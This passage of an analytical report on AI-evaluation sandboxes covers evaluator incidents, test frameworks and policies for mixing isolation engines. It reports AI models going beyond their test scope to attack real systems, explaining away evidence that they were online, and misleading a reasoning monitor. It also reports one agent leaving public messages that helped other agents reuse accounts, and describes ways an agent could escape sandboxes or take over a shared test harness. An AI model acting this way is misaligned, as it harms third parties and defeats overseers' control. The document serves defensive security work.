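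Other Irregular customers also disclosed incidents. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that its models had reached the internet from Irregular's environments, and that one had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Meta disclosed an incident involving its model Muse Spark 1.1 on August 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a Reuters story in The News. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website also lists Google as a customer, though Google has not been linked to any of these incidents.

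Irregular, the evaluator, and Anthropic disagree about how far the problem extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to "a single evaluation scenario" and says that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue. Anthropic describes three incidents in three different scenarios. Both accounts could be accurate if the problematic company name appeared in only one scenario while the internet connection was open in several. Irregular concentrates on the name and says little about Anthropic's other two incidents. The difference matters because retiring one scenario would fix the problem with the name but would not close an internet connection that was also open in other scenarios.

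The companies also describe the cause differently. OpenAI and Meta refer to a misconfiguration in Irregular's environment, while Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. Each company has a reason to prefer its own version, since an evaluator would rather have had one problem than several, and an AI company would rather blame a supplier's settings than its own model.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the first review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same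 evaluator.

The three AI companies shared an operator and its network settings. Nothing in their accounts suggests that an engine flaw was involved, and the connection would still have been open if each had used a different engine. The companies had also trained their models separately, yet models from all three attacked real systems.

If each company had used a different evaluator, the problem would have been limited to one company at a time, but sharing one evaluator, Irregular, helped the warning spread. Anthropic found its three incidents on July 24 and told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. With three unrelated evaluators, a mistake found at one would have given the others less reason to check.

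Before then, however, sharing an evaluator had not brought much scrutiny. For at least six months, from the January incident until Anthropic's review, neither Irregular nor its customers noticed the open connection. Reading transcripts was an inefficient way to find it, because only six of the 141,006 runs contained an attack. Someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing an attack. Trying to load an outside web page from inside each environment before the test began would have taken seconds.

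Anthropic also tested whether other layers of defense would have stopped the three incidents from its first report. The filters it uses to block cyberattacks by its released models, which were off during the incidents, would have stopped all three. A separate filter for autonomous coding would have stopped two. But a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the same case was difficult for both the monitor and the model it was supposed to check. A monitor that looked only at network traffic would not have had that weakness.

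### Similar errors at separate organizations

The UK's AI Security Institute might have made a related mistake in tests that OpenAI's August disclosure also covers. The institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. It told them which systems to attack and named some as off limits, but did not explain how they could use the internet. It identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test, two involving an OpenAI model and the rest a model from another company. Its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. Better monitoring, more than any difference in the sandbox, seems to explain why the institute's problem lasted days instead of months.

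In July 2026, researchers reported that commercial coding agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google had similar errors at the sandbox boundary despite their separate designs, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

A common standard can spread an error even more widely. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* described a critical flaw in software kits for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Anthropic, which created the protocol, called the behavior "expected" and declined to change it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The flaw affected the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits, so switching between them would not have removed it.

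## Designs that standardize some parts and vary others

The flaw in the Model Context Protocol kits appeared in four programming languages because every kit followed the same standard. Designers of mixed systems have to decide which shared parts are worth that risk. The projects described here standardize the interface, and sometimes the rules, but leave the choice of engine open.

Inspect, the open-source framework for testing AI models from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), standardizes how tests interact with a sandbox but lets the type of sandbox vary. A researcher writes a test once, and one setting determines where the agent's commands run. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* defines a small set of functions that sandboxes provide, such as running a command or reading a file. Inspect has built-in support for Docker, and add-ons connect it to Kubernetes (which runs containers across many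 machines), virtual machines under Proxmox or Vagrant, the hosted services Daytona and Modal, and NVIDIA's OpenShell.

UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* adds a protocol for choosing among Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox. It treats isolation as three separate questions: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects the host, and what the model can contact over the network. For instance, a test of whether an agent can escape needs strong protection for the host but may not need network access. UK AISI offers Docker for getting started easily and Proxmox's virtual machines for high-risk tests.

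Strength in one part of a sandbox doesn't make up for weakness in another. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests with open internet access, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, but according to the institute's *Incident Report*, none tried to break out of its virtual machine. Replacing the engine that runs the virtual machines would therefore have made no difference. Staff must now justify internet access for each test, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

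A common interface also doesn't make engines fully interchangeable. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes*, tests that need several containers at once work on Daytona but not on Modal. When UK AISI let researchers specify which user account reads or writes a file, each add-on's developers had to write support for it, and Inspect rejects such requests on add-ons without that support. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists different maintainers for the add-ons, including UK AISI for Kubernetes, Meridian Labs for Modal, and the Vector Institute for one that supports Podman, an alternative to Docker.

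Inspect checks that Docker is recent enough to have the features Inspect needs, but it doesn't check for the latest security fixes. Users have to install those themselves, so two laboratories can run the same test through the same interface with very different protection.

### What a flaw in the shared layer would reach

Inspect runs outside the sandbox. It calls the model, sends the model's commands into the sandbox and reads the output. UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day use this channel to attack Inspect's code.

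If Inspect had a bug in how it reads a command's output, an agent could print specially constructed text to take over the process that runs the test, along with any files and credentials available to that process. The agent would not have to break out of Docker or Proxmox, and the same text might work with either. UK AISI has helped three other evaluators adopt its add-ons: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the nonprofits METR and Apollo Research. One exploit could therefore work at four organizations that use different engines.

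A confusing default can spread just as widely. Inspect normally writes a Docker configuration that turns the network off. If a researcher supplies a configuration file, perhaps only to set a memory limit, it completely replaces Inspect's version. Docker allows outgoing internet connections by default, so the agent has internet access unless the researcher's file includes the line that turns the network off.

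METR designed Hawk, its platform for running Inspect tests on Kubernetes, on the assumption that the shared layer can fail. METR's *Isolation Levels* tells engineers to assume that hostile code can bypass every check in the program that runs the test. Hawk therefore repeats the important checks in Kubernetes, which rejects any container setting that METR has not reviewed. The protection is incomplete because an attacker who controlled the program running the test could still change its network rules.

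Hawk also blocks Inspect's "local" option, which runs an agent's commands with no sandbox. The common interface includes this option, so an organization that standardizes on Inspect still has to set its own minimum level of protection.

### Kubernetes agent-sandbox and NVIDIA OpenShell

Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* project standardizes how software creates, pauses and resumes a sandbox, but leaves isolation to a separate engine, such as gVisor or Kata Containers (which runs containers inside small virtual machines). Switching engines mostly requires changing one setting. Starting a new sandbox takes about a second, according to Kubernetes (2026), but operators can avoid this delay by keeping a pool of sandboxes ready.

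The interface also accepts ordinary containers, so a company can follow the standard and still let its agents share the host's kernel. Among the engines, gVisor has an advantage over Kata Containers. Google Cloud built its version on gVisor and added support for Kata, and Kata's developers say their integration works but has limited documentation. Most users will probably choose the better-documented engine, which could produce a monoculture even though the standard was meant to allow variety.

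OpenShell standardizes much more. NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor program that runs inside every sandbox. It starts the agent with reduced rights, enforces the file and network rules, and supplies credentials when a request needs them. The supervisor is the same whether the sandbox is a container or a virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Compute Drivers* shows that the layers overlap, since the Kubernetes option relies on agent-sandbox and the virtual machine option normally relies on libkrun, the engine for which Andronchik and Lokhmakov found neither published flaws nor public fuzzing.

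The arrangement makes it easy to apply one policy to several engines, but also concentrates risk. On August 25, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed several flaws in OpenShell. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), an entry in a Croatian database, describes a sandbox escape with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65083* (2026) gives the same score to a flaw in the interface that creates sandboxes. Other flaws in the group affected the network rules and the proxy that carries requests to AI models.

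The entries classify the flaws by operating system, not by engine. A company that ran OpenShell with Docker on half its Linux computers and with virtual machines on the other half may therefore have had the same flaws on all of them. A virtual machine might still have stopped an agent that got past the supervisor, but it could not have corrected a network rule that the supervisor failed to enforce. The shared layer did simplify the repair, since administrators had only one product to update. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), the escape affected versions up to 0.0.33.

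### What official bodies ask for

In February 2026, CAISI, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. CDO Magazine's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption* (2026) lists three areas of work: US participation in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury adds that the initiative covers methods for testing how agents perform and how well they resist attack.

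Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) classifies the initiative as design and testing standards that were still under deliberation. The initiative does not select a sandbox engine. Pillsbury expects it could eventually influence what governments and regulated companies require from their suppliers. If it does, the tests will matter most to sandbox developers, because a product that fails them will be hard to sell.

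UK AISI's protocol also starts from the risk of each test, although the toolkit supplies three specific products. When official bodies name a product, they often do so to tell people to patch it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) recommended patching OpenShell a day after NVIDIA published the flaws.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, has more detailed requirements. It asks that no component of the boundary contain a known exploitable flaw, that operators measure how quickly they patch, and that software check before every run that the sandbox blocks what it should. It mentions gVisor, Kata and Firecracker as options for stronger isolation but requires none of them.

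### Common tests with a free choice of engine

The loosest mixed policy lets each team choose its engine as long as the sandbox passes a shared set of tests. This mainly guards against careless configuration. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which a model with command-line access tries to escape a container and find a hidden text. The container sits inside a second sandbox, so a successful escape does no harm. UK AISI found that advanced models often escaped from containers with common misconfigurations when asked to. UK AISI keeps some of the tests private, which makes it harder for developers to build a sandbox that stops only the tested escapes.

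A common test has to measure the outcome, because sandbox engines look different from inside. METR warns that gVisor can appear weaker than an ordinary container because some sensitive controls that a container locks seem to be open in gVisor. Those controls belong to gVisor's emulated kernel and don't affect the host, so the stronger engine could fail a checklist written for containers. METR advises judging whether the agent reached the host.

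Testing has little effect on speed, and a quick check would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. The main demand is staff time to adapt the tests to each engine and investigate false alarms. Teams also remain fully responsible for patching whatever they choose.

Passing the tests does not rule out flaws that nobody has thought to test for. A common test suite can also make products more alike, according to Popov and Littlewood's model. Letting teams choose their own engine does not guarantee variety, because they might all choose the same one.

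### Two unlike engines stacked

Stacking is meant to contain an attack that defeats one engine. Docker sells a version of this design for coding agents. Its *Isolation layers* describes a separate microVM for each agent, with further boundaries for the network, Docker's own software, the project folder and credentials. METR offers something similar with Kata. A filter inside the virtual machine restricts the agent's system calls, and a proxy outside it controls which websites the agent can contact. An agent that takes over the virtual machine's kernel still can't add to the websites the proxy allows.

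Both boundaries have to let some things through, and an agent can misuse whatever they allow. GitLab's advisory database describes a flaw in Boxlite, another sandbox for agents, that let code write to folders meant to be read-only. If those folders belong to the host, the agent can plant code there for someone to run later. Some AI companies also run web searches for a model on their own servers. The sandbox's network rules don't affect those searches, so METR tells researchers to treat them as internet access.

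METR's measurements show that the slowdown depends on the work. On half a processor, a loop that started one program after another started about 35 a second with Kata's stricter network settings and about 410 with the open setting. The stricter settings make each program wait until the system has recorded its start. Virtualization doesn't explain the gap, because both runs used the same kind of virtual machine. When 64 such loops ran at once, the difference disappeared. A long calculation would hardly be affected, but a coding agent that runs hundreds of short commands might be.

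Compatibility can be the larger problem. METR also supports Nitro Sandboxes, which are microVMs on Amazon's hardware. They lack a Linux feature that bubblewrap and the Chromium browser use to build their own sandboxes, so an agent inside the strong outer boundary can't use those inner sandboxes. According to CoSAI, gVisor can't run Docker containers inside itself, which rules it out for some software projects.

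Running two engines also requires two sets of fixes and people who understand both. A late fix is less dangerous than with a single engine, but only if the other layer stops the attack.

### A standard engine with staged updates and a fallback

A company can keep the convenience of one engine and still prepare for its failures, for example by staggering updates. Suppose the company with five thousand machines sends each update to 250 of them first and waits a day before updating the rest. An update like CrowdStrike's would then disable 250 machines instead of all five thousand. But if the update fixes a flaw attackers already know, the other 4,750 machines stay exposed for an extra day. The company could shorten the wait for urgent fixes, or start with the machines whose agents handle the least trusted material.

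Every change that can break a sandbox has to go through the same stages, including changes to rules and base images. METR introduced its stricter container rules in stages, with warnings before it began to reject anything. Changes to a base image can easily bypass these stages. Inspect's default Docker image, for example, keeps the same label when the publisher releases new contents, so two machines that use that label can end up with different software. Researchers can request one exact version instead, but then they have to update it themselves.

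The fallback is a second engine that staff keep ready in case the standard one has a known flaw with no fix, or an update goes wrong. It can't help against a flaw that attackers are exploiting in secret, because nobody knows to switch.

Hawk has a working fallback, though METR built it for compatibility. When the operator has chosen Nitro Sandboxes for high-security tests, Hawk automatically moves some tests to gVisor, such as those that need a shared storage volume. This keeps both engines in regular use, so staff are likely to notice if gVisor stops working. If neither is available, Hawk does not run the test, so a failure can't leave an agent in an ordinary container unnoticed.

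Neither of Hawk's two engines can give an agent a graphics processor, which many AI tests need. A researcher can ask for an exception, which lets the part of the test that uses the processor run in an ordinary container that keeps most of the other restrictions. A company might have to make the same exception for its most valuable work.

This policy barely affects speed until the company switches engines. But jobs must work on both engines, so a project that depends on a feature only one engine has loses its fallback. The fallback also needs a named owner and its own patches. If the company let it fall as far behind as the copy of Firecracker in E2B's self-hosted product, switching might only replace one known flaw with another.

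### A split fleet with a fixed number of designs

A split fleet is the only one of these policies that limits the damage from an engine flaw nobody knows about yet without putting every agent behind two engines. The earlier model, in which harm grows with the square of the number of organizations breached, also shows why the number of designs should be small. With *n* independent engines, each serving an equal share of 100 organizations and each with a 5% yearly risk, the expected loss is

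10,000 × (0.05 × 0.95 / n + 0.05²)

The last column of the table below adds a shared layer, such as a common supervisor, with a 1% yearly risk of exposing everyone.

| Number of engines | Expected loss | Expected loss with the shared layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 595 |
| 2 | 263 | 360 |
| 3 | 183 | 282 |
| 4 | 144 | 242 |

A second engine removes about 238 units of expected loss, a third removes 79 and a fourth only 40. For a company with three engines, halving the risk in the shared layer would remove about 49 units, more than adding a fourth engine would. These figures assume that each engine stays just as safe when more are added, which becomes less likely if the same staff have to maintain them all.

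Without a fixed limit on the number of engines, teams tend to add whatever product they like, and the company ends up with sandboxes that nobody has time to maintain. Requiring each new engine to replace an old one would prevent this. The company also needs spare capacity, because shutting down a flawed engine could otherwise halt half its work.

An operator that uses two kinds of engine may also have to run two copies of the management software. OpenShell's gateway, the program that creates sandboxes and distributes their rules, supports only one kind of engine at a time. Running two gateways reduces the damage if one is misconfigured, but both still run the same code.

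Splitting the fleet doesn't stop agents in different sandboxes from helping one another. In UK AISI's July incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to work with other agents and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. An agent that discovered how to escape from one engine could leave similar instructions for every other agent on that engine. Strict egress rules would therefore make a split fleet more effective.

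Speed and compatibility vary between machines under this policy. Developers have to write for the features that all the engines support, or accept that some jobs can run on only part of the fleet. Each urgent fix applies to fewer machines than it would in a uniform fleet, but the security team has more urgent fixes to handle.

### How AI changes the costs

All four policies have been expensive partly because sandbox engines are hard to write. AI is making them easier to write. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using Claude to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the Zig programming language to Rust, covering about 535,000 lines in 11 days. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, but the Rust version is in everyday use. Willison notes that Claude Code has included it since June 2026.

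Bun's Rust port offers less support for diversity than the line count suggests. In a description quoted by Bubbles, Sumner says the code is largely the same, with the same architecture and data structures. Rust's compiler can catch many memory errors, and the port fixed several memory leaks. But a logic error would probably survive, because the agents were reproducing the old design. If a company ported its sandbox engine this way, both engines would fail on any logic error that survived.

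An independent design needs new decisions about how to handle system calls, files and devices. AI can help write one from a specification, but in the programming experiments, AI models often made the same mistakes. Testing the result may also take longer than writing it. Bun already had a large test suite, which the port had to pass on every platform. A standard interface with good public tests would give the developers of a second sandbox engine the same advantage, so standardizing the tests may be the easiest way to encourage variety in the engines.

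AI also makes it cheaper to find flaws, which weakens the argument that a split fleet discourages attackers. Suppose an attacker expects to earn $20,000 from each of the 100 organizations. If finding a flaw in an engine costs $1 million, an engine that all 100 use is worth attacking because it would yield $2 million, but one that only 25 use would yield $500,000, less than the cost of the attack. If AI cuts the cost of finding a flaw to $100,000, both engines become worth attacking, though a split fleet still limits each flaw to 25 victims.

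Defenders can also use the models that escape from badly configured containers in UK AISI's tests to find which settings to correct. The maintainers of a single engine could examine every release before attackers see it, at $100,000 a search. Examining four engines as thoroughly would cost $400,000, and developers would have to review and test four sets of fixes.

There is much less evidence that AI speeds up the whole repair process than that it finds flaws. An AI agent may write a fix within hours, but people then have to check, release and install it. Faster coding doesn't shorten the downstream lag that Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured unless the product's developers also automate their updates. Automatic updates, however, bring back the danger of a faulty update reaching every machine at once. AI can also help attackers turn a published fix into an exploit while customers wait for the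 update.

Whether AI strengthens the case for one engine or for several depends largely on whether defenders can fix nearly all the flaws that models can find. If an engine contains a limited number of such flaws, its maintainers can remove most of them before release, and concentrating that effort on one small engine becomes more attractive as models improve. If each new version adds flaws, or the next generation of models finds what the last one missed, relying on a universal engine will keep exposing everyone at once. CoSAI expects flaws to keep appearing. It says nobody can keep a promise of zero known flaws, and asks for patching deadlines and backup protections instead. That view is most likely to prove too pessimistic for small engines with little new code, such as Firecracker, and much less likely to for the Linux kernel, which has thousands of published flaws.
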